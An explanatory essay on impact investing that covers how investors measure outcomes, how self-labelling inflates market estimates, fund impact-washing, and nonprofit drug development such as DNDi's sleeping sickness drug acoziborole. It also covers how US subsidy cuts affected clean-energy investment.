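| Output | Pairs of glasses sold | 100,000 | $10 |
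| Outcome | Customers who see better | 60,000 | $17 |
| Outcome the company caused | Those who would not have bought similar glasses elsewhere | 36,000 | $28 |
| Outcome the foundation caused | Those the company would not have reached without the foundation | 9,000 | $111 |

The numbers shrink for ordinary reasons. Some customers bought a spare pair, so the company served only 80,000 people. A quarter of them got the wrong lenses or stopped wearing the glasses. Of the 60,000 who see better, 40 percent would have bought a similar pair from another shop. Without the foundation's investment, the company would have found other investors and reached three-quarters as many people.

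Most impact reports would give only the 100,000 pairs sold, because the company already has its sales figures. That figure is true, but a donor who took $10 as the cost of helping someone see would be wrong by a factor of eleven. The table also leaves out any harm. Veronese points out that if the glasses are cheap because people make them in unsafe factories, the company may not be doing good overall.

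Few impact investors follow up on whether their strategy is having a positive effect, according to *Many ‘Impact Investors’ Don’t Track Whether Their Investments Are Good for Society* (2025), a Chronicle of Philanthropy article by the researchers behind a study in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Many assume that certain businesses, such as solar companies, are good for society.

### What the main tools can establish

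IRIS+, a free catalogue from the Global Impact Investing Network, gives standard definitions for outputs and some outcomes. One of its metrics counts individual clients, so the glasses company would report 80,000 people instead of 100,000 pairs. An investor could then compare the company with others that used the same definition. But a standard definition doesn't make the number more accurate or show what happened to the clients.

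The five dimensions of impact cover more of the chain. They came out of the Impact Management Project, which brought together more than 3,000 companies and investors between 2016 and 2018, according to Murray's *How to get more impact into investing*. An investor describes what changed, for whom, by how much, how much of the change was additional, and how likely the result is to differ from the plan. But a fund can answer the additionality question with its own opinion, so its answer shows only that someone considered the question.

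Investors can also sign the Operating Principles for Impact Management, which cover how they set goals, track results and sell their holdings. Signatories publish a yearly statement and hire an independent reviewer at regular intervals. The reviewer checks the investor's procedures, not the benefits of its investments, so a fund that tracks results well could pass even if its companies had achieved very little.

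Lean Data, which Acumen developed, consists of short surveys of a company's customers, usually by phone. Suppose the glasses company's investors pay for interviews with 300 randomly chosen customers, and 225 of them, or 75 percent, say they see better. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The IRIS+ count gave 80,000 clients. The survey suggests that between 56,000 and 64,000 of them benefited, which is a much more useful number for someone deciding whether to invest again. The same kind of comparison cut Acumen's claim about energy access roughly in half.

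A survey still can't establish what the glasses caused. Customers may overstate the benefits to be polite, and those who threw their glasses away may not pick up the phone. Interviewers can ask whether a customer could have bought a similar pair elsewhere, but the answer is a guess. A much better method is to choose by lottery which villages the company serves first and compare them with the villages still waiting.

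Climate investors often have to judge a company before it has sold anything, so they forecast the emissions it will avoid:

avoided emissions = units sold × (emissions from the alternative − emissions from the product).

Suppose a company expects to have a million heat pumps in use by 2040. Each one emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide a year and replaces a gas boiler that emits 3 tonnes, so the company forecasts a saving of 2 million tonnes a year. If half the buyers would otherwise have bought another company's heat pump, the saving is only 1 million tonnes. If the company also sells only a tenth as many as it expected, the saving falls to 100,000 tonnes, a twentieth of the forecast. Breakthrough Energy Ventures' half-gigaton test depends on a forecast of this kind. A total of such forecasts should not be reported as emissions already avoided.

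### How self-labelling inflates the market

*State and Size of the Impact Investing Market 2026* (Walsh, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the Global Impact Investing Network's latest estimate of the market, $1.76 trillion. The estimate covers more than 3,000 organisations.

ImpactAlpha's *And the size of the impact investing market is $1.5 trillion…ish* explains how the Global Impact Investing Network reached its 2024 estimate of $1.571 trillion. Researchers started with the self-reported assets of 2,767 organisations, then estimated figures for another 1,140 by matching them with similar organisations. They assumed that they had found only 85 percent of the market, so they raised the total by nearly 18 percent. About $236 billion of the estimate therefore represents investors they had not identified.

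According to Murray, an organisation must show that it intends to do good, seeks a financial return and measures its results to be included in the data. It doesn't have to show that its money made a difference. Suppose a pension fund already owns $10 billion of bonds that paid for wind farms. If it starts calling them impact investments and reporting how much electricity the wind farms produce, the measured market grows by $10 billion without any new money for wind power.

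A few large investors can change the total a lot by relabelling assets they already own. In the network's 2026 survey, 28 percent of the investors held 93 percent of the assets. Japan's state pension fund, GPIF (2026), cites reports that impact assets there have recently grown much faster than sustainable investment as a whole. That growth could come from new money or from relabelling existing assets.

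Estimates of the market's size also depend on how strictly impact investing is defined. IFC's *Growing Impact* (2020) estimated that private impact investing could be as large as $2.1 trillion, but that investors clearly measured the impact of only $505 billion.

In the 2026 survey, 91 percent of investors were satisfied with their impact and 71 percent with their financial results. I suspect many are more satisfied with their impact because beliefs about it are harder to disprove with numbers, though their companies may really be better at doing good than at making money.

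### Do labelled funds own different companies?

Funds that hold listed shares publish what they own, so researchers can check whether a "green" or "impact" fund differs from an ordinary one. Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and their colleagues compared 6,888 European funds using a method ecologists use to compare habitats, treating each fund as a habitat and the companies it owns as species. *Sustainable finance* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2025) reports that green funds often looked strikingly similar to conventional ones, though energy funds were an exception.

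The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, studied funds that claim to support the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of 17 aims such as ending poverty. CMS's *ESMA reports on impact-washing concerns around funds* explains that ESMA identified these funds from their names, strategies and investor documents. They were no better aligned with the goals than other funds. The trade publication IPE reports that the companies they held had slightly lower emissions from their own operations, but that emissions from those companies' suppliers and customers seemed to be over 50 percent higher.

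Veronese found more favourable results for US funds. Funds that built their strategy around the UN goals had about half as many stocks in common with other funds and held shares for up to four years. But he wrote the paper for the asset manager BlackRock, and owning unusual shares doesn't show that a fund did any good.

The best evidence for the impact label comes from *Decoding Sustainable Investment Strategies* (Yang and Yasuda, 2025), which used machine learning to sort 1,523 sustainable US funds by the aims in their prospectuses. Funds holding 88 percent of the assets considered sustainability mainly for financial reasons, and another 10 percent avoided companies on moral grounds. Only 2 percent, or about $34 billion, aimed for impact. Those were also the only funds associated with falling carbon intensity (emissions relative to a company's size) at the companies they owned. The funds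 may have caused this or may have picked companies that were already cutting emissions. Either way, investors who choose a "sustainable" fund because they want impact will usually get one that doesn't aim for it.

EU disclosure rules classify funds whose main objective is sustainability under Article 9, and funds that only promote environmental or social characteristics alongside financial goals under Article 8. Shortly before more detailed rules took effect in January 2023, managers moved hundreds of funds from Article 9 to Article 8. They had probably overstated the sustainability of some of these funds. But the EU hadn't clearly defined a sustainable investment, so cautious managers might also have downgraded funds they had described accurately.

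The downgraded label, Article 8, isn't very demanding. InfluenceMap's *EU Funds* found that Article 8 funds had €43.8 billion in fossil fuel companies and €39.4 billion in green ones, while Article 9 funds had €581 million in fossil fuel companies and €11.2 billion in green ones.

The EU has since set minimum standards for funds with words such as "Sustainable" or "Impact" in their names. The campaign group Urgewald (2026) examined 4,037 of these funds and found that, before the regulator published the standards in 2024, about half held fossil fuel investments that the standards would rule out, worth €18.0 billion. Urgewald thinks the new rules have made fund names clearer for consumers. But the rules concern what a fund avoids, and a fund can avoid oil companies without improving anything.

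Regulators have mostly brought cases over promises they could easily check. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the asset manager DWS $19 million for overstating how it used environmental and social information when choosing investments. In 2024 an Australian court fined Vanguard A$12.9 million because it had not screened many of the bonds in an "ethically conscious" fund as it had promised. Regulators would find it much harder to prove in court that a fund had not caused the benefits it claimed. Mirova's *Market Review of Environmental Impact Claims of Retail Investment Funds in Europe* summarises a study of 454 large environmental funds, of which 27 percent claimed to have an environmental impact. None of these funds could substantiate the claim well enough to satisfy EU guidance on consumer advertising.

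### Should funds pay managers for impact?

Private funds can write their impact goals into contracts. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) is based on 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds, covering their agreements with investors and with 93 companies.

| Term in the fund's agreement with its investors | Share of funds |
|---|---|
| Any statement of social or environmental aims | 98% |
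| Considers impact when choosing investments | 77% |
| Measures social impact | 72% |
| Uses an outside monitor or reporting system | 28% |
| Has an impact committee | 17% |
| Ties managers' pay to impact | 9% |

The contracts with companies contained fewer such promises. Only 20 percent provided for measuring the social or environmental benefit, and 2 percent tied pay to it. Some companies may not need these terms, since a solar developer can hardly make money without producing clean power. But if a glasses company can earn more by selling designer frames in the capital, only its contract or its owners will stop it from doing so.

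The funds volunteered their documents, and most of the managers the researchers' university contacted didn't respond, so the sample may make funds look better than they are. The newest contracts are from 2016, but a more recent survey, Wharton's *Operationalizing Impact 2025* (2025), found a similar pattern. Funds emphasized impact slightly more than financial performance in their marketing, but put financial performance first in training and pay.

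Paying managers only for profit can lead them to neglect impact. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if someone has two tasks and you pay for only one, they will neglect the other whenever the two compete for their time. But paying for a poor measure of impact can also backfire. If the fund's managers earned a bonus for every pair of glasses sold, they would push the company towards city customers who already own a pair, because they are the easiest to reach. Acumen's count of lives has a similar flaw, since it favours lanterns over farm businesses.

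When nobody can measure the important task well, it can be better to pay a flat salary and supervise the work. Geczy and colleagues found that almost all impact funds gave investors an advisory role, with considerable oversight of which deals the fund chose, and most asked for a seat on the board of the company they were investing in. The researchers were puzzled that so many funds also kept the usual share of profits.

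Nobody yet knows whether impact terms change what managers do. Geczy and colleagues had access to the contracts but not to data on the results. They found that among funds seeking market-rate returns, those that promised their investors more on impact also put more impact terms in their contracts with companies. This suggests the promises have some effect, though committed managers might have included the same terms without them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do impact investors walk their talk on delivering social impact* discusses whether funds avoid tying pay to impact because they aren't serious about impact or because they find it hard to measure. Both explanations probably apply to some funds.

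If an AI safety fund paid its managers for each AI model its companies tested, it would get a lot of quick tests. The fund would do better to pay managers a salary, have independent experts review a few tests each year, and let investors replace managers whose companies do poor work.

### Can small companies afford to measure more?

Fund managers often reply that good measurement costs money and that small companies can't run trials. Suppose half of the glasses company's potential customers have paid work, and investors want to know whether glasses raise this to 55 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need

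(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

people in each group. If each interview costs $30 and researchers interview everyone twice, the interviews alone cost about $187,000. That is a fifth of Acumen's average investment in a company, so it would be foolish to demand a trial from every company.

The 300-person phone survey would cost only $9,000 at the same price, about 1 percent of the investment. Funders can also share trials. If a good trial shows that glasses help people find work, another company selling similar glasses to similar people needs to show only that its customers wear them and didn't have a pair before. A company can also report, at no extra cost, that it sold 100,000 pairs rather than that it changed 100,000 lives.

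The excuse that investors can't afford to do more than count sales also applies to little of the money. Most impact assets belong to large investors, and the private equity firm TPG alone manages $25 billion of them, according to Murray. TPG can afford better measurement, since it built its own research unit, Y Analytics, to assess impact.

An AI safety company with a dozen customers could never find enough people for a trial, but a cheaper test may be possible. A funder could pay independent researchers to plant known flaws in several AI models, then compare how many the company's product finds with how many the developers' usual checks find. Unlike a count of the models tested, this would show whether the product adds anything. The funder would still need to ask the developers whether they fix the flaws the product finds in their own models.

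## When does a nonprofit developer do better than a funded company?

A nonprofit developer does better when the people who need a product can't pay for it, it is clear what the product must do, and companies are willing to share what they own. The best evidence comes from drugs for neglected diseases, which mostly affect poor people in poor countries. Nonprofits have developed drugs that investors had no reason to finance. They say they spend a small fraction of what drug companies do, but that comparison depends heavily on which costs each side counts.

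### Why investors stayed away

Start Up's *Can Diseases of Poverty Pay?* says drugs for these diseases are scarce because they lack a commercial return, even though scientists understood the drug targets well and the research was fairly cheap. US regulators have approved more than 1,000 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) since 2008, but only 13 were for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026).

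Sleeping sickness is a good example. Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes it, mostly in remote parts of Africa, and the disease is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*).

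Suppose a company spends €60 million on a better drug for sleeping sickness and treats 600 patients a year, slightly more than the reported cases of the most common form in 2024. To break even over ten years, it would have to charge each patient €10,000. Most patients live by farming, fishing or hunting and couldn't pay that. There were far more patients in 1998, when African countries reported nearly 40,000 cases, but they couldn't pay either. The company would also lose customers if its drug worked well, because cured people stop passing the parasite on.

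### How a product development partnership works

A **product development partnership (PDP)** is a nonprofit that runs a portfolio of drug, vaccine or diagnostic projects with companies and universities. Two of the best known are the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), set up in 1999, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), set up in 2003. Neither has a laboratory, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. A typical drug project has five steps:

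1. Governments and foundations give the partnership grants, often for several years at a time.
2. Its staff decide what patients need and look for compounds that might work, often in drug companies' collections.
3. Universities, companies and contractors test the compounds. After each stage, the staff decide whether to continue or stop.
4. A drug company applies for approval and manufactures the drug.
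5. Contracts keep the drug affordable. Donors have already paid for the research, so the price doesn't have to cover it.

Companies can afford to share these compounds because they don't expect to make money from them. They also care about their reputations. The Access to Medicine Index ranks 20 large drug companies on how well they serve poorer countries, and many institutional investors follow it. DNDi's research director, Laurent Fraisse, complains that companies can score well by donating existing drugs instead of looking for new ones. The foundation that compiles the index replies that donations don't make up for a lack of research.

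MMV worked with the Swiss company Novartis on Coartem Baby, the first malaria treatment for newborns and young infants. The World Health Organization (WHO) added it to its list of quality-approved medicines in April 2026.

### Acoziborole, from compound to patient

DNDi started work on sleeping sickness in 2005. It and a Swiss research institute searched the French company Sanofi's collection and found fexinidazole, a molecule that another company had discovered in 1978. DNDi ran the trials, and Sanofi won approval for the drug and began donating it to the WHO in 2018. Patients could take pills instead of injections, but the treatment lasted ten days and could cause vomiting and heart-rhythm problems, as NPR's *A new drug could be the beginning of the end* (2026) reports.

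A company that owned fexinidazole would have had little reason to pay for a rival drug for the same few patients. DNDi went on to develop one, acoziborole. It came from the boron chemistry of Anacor, whose shares later earned the Gates Foundation an accidental profit. Patients take a single dose of three tablets. The drug treats both early and late stages of the disease, so patients no longer need a spinal tap to find out which treatment to have.

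DNDi tested acoziborole in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea with the two countries' sleeping sickness programmes, while Sanofi handled the application for approval, according to MSF South Asia. AP's *New sleeping sickness pill gets nod* (2026) reports that more than 95 percent of about 200 patients were considered cured 18 months later. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the drug clearly works. But the trial was too small to rule out rare serious reactions. If the drug caused one in every 500 patients, there would still be a two-in-three chance of seeing none among 200.

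On 27 February 2026 a committee of the European Medicines Agency gave acoziborole a positive opinion, under a procedure for medicines for use outside the European Union. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has the most cases, registered the drug in June. In November, 150 health workers from 50 facilities there learned to find suitable patients, give them the drug and watch for side effects, according to allAfrica's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026). Sanofi has promised to donate the tablets, so patients won't pay for them.

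Acoziborole is for people aged 12 or over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. KBC's *Breakthrough single-dose treatment for Sleeping Sickness gets EU nod* reports that a trial in younger children is under way. Laboratory tests by Kaiser (2026), in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, suggest that the drug should also work against the rarer East African form of the disease, though only a trial in patients could confirm that.

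Health workers used fly control, testing and older drugs, not acoziborole, to cut reported cases from nearly 40,000 in 1998 to fewer than 600 in 2024. If acoziborole only treated 600 people a year for ten years, a development cost of €60 million would be very high, since most of those patients could have taken fexinidazole. The case for it depends on whether a single-dose treatment helps to eliminate the disease, which the WHO hopes to do by 2030. Monica Mugnier, who studies the parasite at Johns Hopkins University, told AP that it isn't yet clear how big a turning point the drug will be, partly because scientists don't know everywhere the parasite may be hiding.

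### What else have the partnerships produced?

DNDi had delivered 13 treatments before acoziborole, according to Pharmacally's *CHMP Backs Single-Dose Acoziborole to End Gambiense Sleeping Sickness Era*. Other partnerships have helped develop the first drug approved for highly resistant tuberculosis and a single-dose treatment that stops one kind of malaria from coming back. Medicines Development for Global Health, an Australian nonprofit, won US approval for moxidectin, a river blindness drug, and now distributes it. Devpolicy Blog reports that more than 110,000 people in Ghana and 10,000 in Angola received it in the past year.

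Some of these products reach a lot of people, but independent evidence of how much good the partnerships do for the money is harder to find. Much of the published evidence comes from the partnerships themselves or from research their funders paid for. *Investment in R&D for neglected diseases delivers an outstanding societal return*, a press release on News Ghana, claims that every dollar spent on neglected disease research produces $405 of benefits to society. The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Coefficient Giving funded the study behind it.

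The $405 return covers research by companies and universities too, so it can't show that nonprofits do better. More than 70 percent of the benefit comes from a model of what will happen by 2040. The study values 2.83 billion years of healthy life at $49.7 trillion, or about $17,600 per healthy year. Someone who valued a healthy year at a tenth of that would calculate a return of about $40. That would still be excellent, but funders shouldn't rely much on the exact number.

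### Are nonprofit drugs really cheaper?

DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts the cost of developing a new chemical entity at €60–190 million, including failures. Combining or repurposing existing drugs costs €4–32 million. *Keeping the Promise* (2023), which argues for product development partnerships, compares the first range with €1.2 billion for a private company, while Health Policy Watch compares it with $2.6 billion.

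The way each side counts failures makes a big difference. Suppose half of all projects fail at each of three stages.

| Stage | Cost per project | Projects needed for one drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | €5m | 8 | €40m |
| Safety trial | €5m | 4 | €20m |
| Trials in patients | €25m | 2 | €50m |
| All stages | €35m | | €110m |

The successful drug cost €35 million, but the developer had to spend €110 million in total to get it. If only a quarter of drugs passed the trials in patients, the developer would need twice as many projects at every stage, and the total would be €220 million. DNDi has finished too few projects to know its long-run failure rate, so it takes costs from eight projects and adjusts them using average failure rates.

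Investors also forgo other returns while they wait for a drug to be approved. If they spent the €110 million an average of eight years before approval and could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, the drug would have cost them about €236 million. The $2.6 billion estimate includes forgone returns, but DNDi's range doesn't appear to. The €1.2 billion figure excludes them, so it is the fairer comparison, and it is still 6 to 20 times DNDi's estimate.

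DNDi's figures leave out work that companies do for free, which DNDi says averages 12.5 percent of its total spending. Adding that much would raise €190 million to about €214 million, so it explains little of the gap. The cost of discovering the compounds may be a bigger omission. DNDi didn't have to pay for the 1970s research that produced fexinidazole. DNDi (2019) acknowledges that its figures also exclude studies after approval and the cost of getting drugs to patients.

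The kind of drug matters too. A trial of about 200 patients was enough for acoziborole, while a new heart drug may need thousands. Some early enthusiasts ignored such differences. Endpoints News' *A radically inexpensive, non-profit approach can transform drug R&D* is a sceptical reply to a *Nature* article on DNDi. The *Nature* article noted that DNDi had won approval for six treatments with $290 million, a quarter of what a company spends on one drug. But those six were improved versions or combinations of existing drugs. The MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity that helped found DNDi, counted DNDi's new chemical entities separately, as drugs still in development.

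I think DNDi probably develops drugs cheaply, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the saving comes from being a nonprofit. A company might also have developed acoziborole cheaply if someone had paid it to. To find out, researchers would need to compare nonprofits and companies working on similar drugs, but few companies work on these diseases without a nonprofit partner.

### When donors cut back

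Companies, governments and charities spent $4.17 billion on neglected disease research in 2023, according to *Smart Decisions* (2025), Impact Global Health's report on the annual G-FINDER survey. That was nearly $650 million less than in 2018, after inflation. Funding for product development partnerships (PDPs) had fallen for five years in a row, to a record low.

The next survey covers 2024. Anderson reports that the Gates Foundation, by far the partnerships' largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter that year. The UK, their largest government funder, raised its support by 55 percent from $40 million, but is now cutting its total aid budget. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23 percent in 2025.

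The Gates Foundation supplied 83 percent of philanthropic funding for neglected disease research in 2023, and a donor that large is hard to replace. Swissinfo reports that the finances of MMV, DNDi and a sister organisation that develops antibiotics are secure for the next five years because of multi-year grants. The grants should keep them open, but DNDi's cut shows that an organisation can survive and still do much less research.

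The companies are leaving as well. Their spending on neglected disease research fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024. DNDi had 15 drug company partners in 2015 and now has five. It can turn to universities and contractors, but universities have less capacity and contractors are expensive. In June 2026 DNDi, MMV and the antibiotics group formed an alliance to share some of this work.

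Cuts to other aid can also waste the research, because even a free drug doesn't help patients who are never tested. allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action* reports that abrupt aid cuts have disrupted treatment and disease monitoring, and put donated medicines at risk of expiring.

Devpolicy Blog proposes an endowment to make funding steadier. Fifteen governments, development banks and other investors would each put in $2 billion, and the fund would spend a 4 percent return, or $1.2 billion a year, on research and access to medicines. Investors could withdraw their money after ten years. Until then, each would in effect donate $80 million a year by giving up the return. Some governments might find a repayable investment easier to approve than a grant, but if all the investors withdrew after ten years, the partnerships' funding would be as unsteady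 as before.

### Who decides what to stop?

A company eventually loses its customers if they don't want what it makes. Patients don't pay a product development partnership (PDP), so it can't use sales to decide whether to spend its next million euros on sleeping sickness, with fewer than 600 reported cases of the common form in 2024, or dengue, with 15.1 million. Its staff and donors have to decide from medical evidence, and donors may prefer a disease close to elimination because success would be easy to announce.

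Weak projects can also last too long, because staff believe in their drug and donors don't like to hear that their money went to a failure. In the example above, stopping a doomed drug before patient trials would save €25 million, more than twice the cost of all the earlier work on it. A partnership could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which results would end a project and asking outside scientists to check them.

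At the 2026 World Health Summit in Berlin, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at Germany's research ministry, made a similar complaint about whole organisations. She called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal", but said funders could no longer promise that a good PDP would always find money. That uncertainty might push PDPs to merge or drop weak projects, but donors could also use the wrong criteria to decide which PDPs survive. Peter Beyer of the antibiotics group told Swissinfo that members of parliament now ask how the work will benefit their own people, and a sleeping sickness drug could easily fail that test.

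A nonprofit developer can do better than a company after a product candidate fails. When two failed trials ended work on a late-stage HIV vaccine, the industry's spending on HIV vaccine research halved, according to Impact Global Health. Stopping that vaccine was sensible, but people still needed an HIV vaccine. A nonprofit committed to the disease would have more reason to move the money to the next candidate.

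### When the nonprofit form fits

Acoziborole met all three conditions. The patients couldn't pay, doctors knew they needed a safe, single-dose treatment, and companies contributed chemistry and manufacturing. If any condition is missing, another arrangement may work better.

When buyers can pay, a company can usually raise money and grow faster than a nonprofit. A nonprofit may still be useful if the company charges too much. DNDi's hepatitis C drug first sold for less than $300 in Malaysia, while a patented drug for the same disease cost $11,000. If buyers would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, funders can instead make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy the product once it is developed.

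Without a clear target, a nonprofit can spend years on work that no customer or regulator tests. Grants to several competing research groups are probably safer until someone knows what to build. A nonprofit whose partners won't share their compounds or factories has to pay for its own, which removes much of its cost advantage. If one company has the necessary technology and staff, a funder can hire that company to do the research, as the Gates Foundation did with Anacor.

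An AI safety funder could apply the same conditions to a tool that lets independent researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researchers may have little money, and the funder could specify which planted flaws the tool must find. The hardest condition to meet would be getting AI developers to give access to their models. A drug company gives up little when it shares a compound it has abandoned, but an AI developer would be opening its most valuable product to people looking for faults. The funder should get developers to agree to this in writing before it pays to set up the nonprofit.

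## How much of climate and vaccine investing rests on demand created by policy?

Investment in carbon removal and in vaccines for poor countries rests almost entirely on demand created by governments, donors and a few companies. Solar power depended on public support for years before it became cheap enough for many customers to want it without that support. When the US cut its climate subsidies in 2025, electric car sales fell and companies cancelled hydrogen plants, but venture investors put more money into technologies that could power AI data centres.

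### Why buyers pay too little

Suppose a builder can buy ordinary cement for $100 a tonne or clean cement for $140. A tonne of ordinary cement emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, causing $80 of damage, and clean cement emits none. The world would be $40 better off if the builder chose clean cement. But almost all of the $80 benefit goes to other people, so the builder buys ordinary cement to save $40.

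| Policy | Ordinary cement | Clean cement | Who pays for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $140 | Nobody, so builders don't switch |
| Rule that requires clean cement | Banned | $140 | Builders and their customers |
| Tax of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide | $180 | $140 | Builders and their customers |
| Subsidy of $45 per tonne of clean cement | $100 | $95 | Taxpayers |
| Promise to pay $45 towards each of the first million tonnes | $100 | $95 | Whoever made the promise |

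The first three policies can last indefinitely, while the promise ends after a million tonnes and $45 million. A donor can't pass a law or levy a tax, but it can make a promise of that size.

### How solar power became cheap

Germany paid for much of the early growth in solar power through a **feed-in tariff**, which gave owners of solar panels long contracts to sell electricity at a guaranteed price above retail. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, reports that Germany raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, and that the country's renewables market soon quadrupled.

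With so many orders, equipment suppliers could design machines for solar factories instead of adapting ones from the computer industry, and panel makers could automate. By 2012, panels cost 16 percent of what they had cost before the 2000 law.

By then Chinese companies were leading the cost cuts. Entrepreneurs who had trained in Australia set up factories with help from city governments, and German customers bought many of their panels. The industry spent $30 billion on equipment from Europe, the US and Japan. After 2009 the Chinese government offered manufacturers billion-dollar credit lines. In 2011 it introduced its own feed-in tariff, which kept the industry growing as Germany reformed its subsidies.

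Gregory Nemet, who wrote a book on the history of solar power, says that German demand "catalyzed the learning curve", according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity*. A learning curve describes how costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. If the price falls by 20 percent each time the total number of panels ever made doubles, then after *n* doublings

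price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

Suppose the world has installed one gigawatt of solar panels, which cost $5 a watt and could compete without subsidies at $1. If the price falls 20% at the end of each doubling of installed capacity, buyers need subsidies until the end of the eighth doubling, at a total cost of about $95 billion. The subsidies rise from $4 billion for the first doubling to $20 billion for the sixth, because buyers install 32 times as many panels, even though each watt needs less than a sixth of the original subsidy.

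No venture fund could pay that much. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, for example, had raised $3.5 billion for all its companies by 2025. A manufacturer would have little reason to pay it, because its competitors would learn from its experience and sell at the same low price.

The tariff was only partly responsible for making solar panels cheaper. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Solar Panels Became Cheap* (the institute is separate from Gates's organisation) identifies larger factories and more efficient panels as the main causes. German orders clearly helped to fill the factories, but research probably did more than those orders to improve efficiency.

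Private investors mattered too, mostly after governments had created the demand. Western stock markets financed much of the expansion in Chinese solar manufacturing. But cheap standard panels undercut new solar designs, which is one reason venture investors lost so much in the clean technology bust. Even two big German producers, Q-Cells and Solarworld, got into trouble when they couldn't cut costs as fast as Chinese companies.

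A tariff that pays the same for all solar electricity favours whichever design is already cheapest. *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from the US think tank ITIF, recommends paying more for power from alternative designs and funding more research on them. A funder that promises to buy a product also has to choose between getting the current version cheaply and encouraging a better one.

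### What happened when the US cut its subsidies

In July 2025 the US enacted the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended or shortened many climate tax credits. Electric car buyers lost a $7,500 credit. Solar and wind projects could keep their credits if construction began by 4 July 2026 or if they were running by the end of 2027, as T&D World's *Research* (2026) explains.

Elemental uses philanthropic money to support climate start-ups. In 2025, shifts in federal policy led 90 percent of its companies to significantly change their expansion, hiring or fundraising plans, according to *The audacity to build what the future requires* (Karris, 2026). Many struggled, but others sped up because demand from AI and infrastructure was strong.

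US investment in clean energy and transport, including what households spend on electric cars, was $59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026). That was 22 percent less than a year earlier.

| Type of spending | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Battery factories | −43% |
| Electric and other zero-emission vehicles | −42% |
| Wind farms | −40% |
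| Large solar and storage projects | +3% |
| Heat pumps | +10% |
| Solar factories | +26% |

The drop in car sales overstates the lasting damage, because buyers rushed to use the credit before it expired in the third quarter of 2025. The figure for solar projects may understate the damage, because developers rushed to start building before the July 2026 deadline. The data also change a lot after publication. The previous edition of Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) put second-quarter investment at $75 billion, but the November figures imply about $61 billion.

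China had a similar rush and slump. It moved new renewable power to market prices and began to phase out a tax exemption for electric cars. Its clean investment then fell by 49 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group data summarised in *Global cleantech investments report a significant decline* (Rashev, 2026).

Subsidising production isn't always enough to sustain investment, as US battery manufacturing shows. Battery makers keep their full tax credit until 2029, according to S&P Global's *Energy Transition Highlights* (2026). Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026) reports that US capacity to make battery cells roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. But policy changes over the same period reduced expected demand for batteries, and companies are now spending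 much less on new factories.

Companies abandoned about $35 billion of US clean energy projects in 2025, roughly three dollars for every dollar of new projects they announced, according to Mother Jones' *The United States Sacrificed $35 Billion in Clean Energy Projects Last Year* (2026). The figures come from E2, a business group that campaigns for clean energy. E2 later estimated that 216 disrupted or cancelled projects had reduced capital investment by $68.2 billion by May 2026, according to PV Tech's *OBBBA has cost over US$100 billion in clean energy investment, says E2*. That count starts in January 2025, six months before the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA) passed, and some of the projects would have failed under any policy. E2's research director warned against blaming a single law.

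The newest technologies were already fragile. Between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, US companies cancelled $17 billion of projects in fields such as hydrogen, clean fuels and green cement, and invested only $15 billion, according to Latitude Media's *Industrial decarbonization investments are struggling*. Developers also cancelled a $7 billion hydrogen project in the second quarter of 2026. Customers have little reason to pay extra for these products, since a building made with clean cement, for example, is much the same as any other. In Europe, hydrogen developers are holding back because they don't know whether the EU will keep its plans to make industry use hydrogen.

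Venture investment in climate technology still rose 55 percent to $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). But Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports that investors made fewer deals than in any half-year on record. Seventeen climate companies went public in those six months, and three of them, including Fervo, raised about 65 percent of the money. The Los Angeles Times' *AI power boom sparks record rush into climate tech deals* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the situation "feast and famine", with food and agriculture companies still struggling.

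Specialist climate funds are also struggling, and 2026 could be their worst year for fundraising since 2015. Rozmaryn (2026), in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*, thinks this is good news because ordinary investors now finance the technologies these funds once backed. That is a reasonable view of geothermal power, because data centres need electricity, but they have no similar need for clean cement.

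### Can companies do without subsidies?

The US cuts are a good argument for Breakthrough Energy Ventures' rule that products should succeed without permanent subsidies, because a company that depends on a tax credit can lose its market if a single vote ends the credit.

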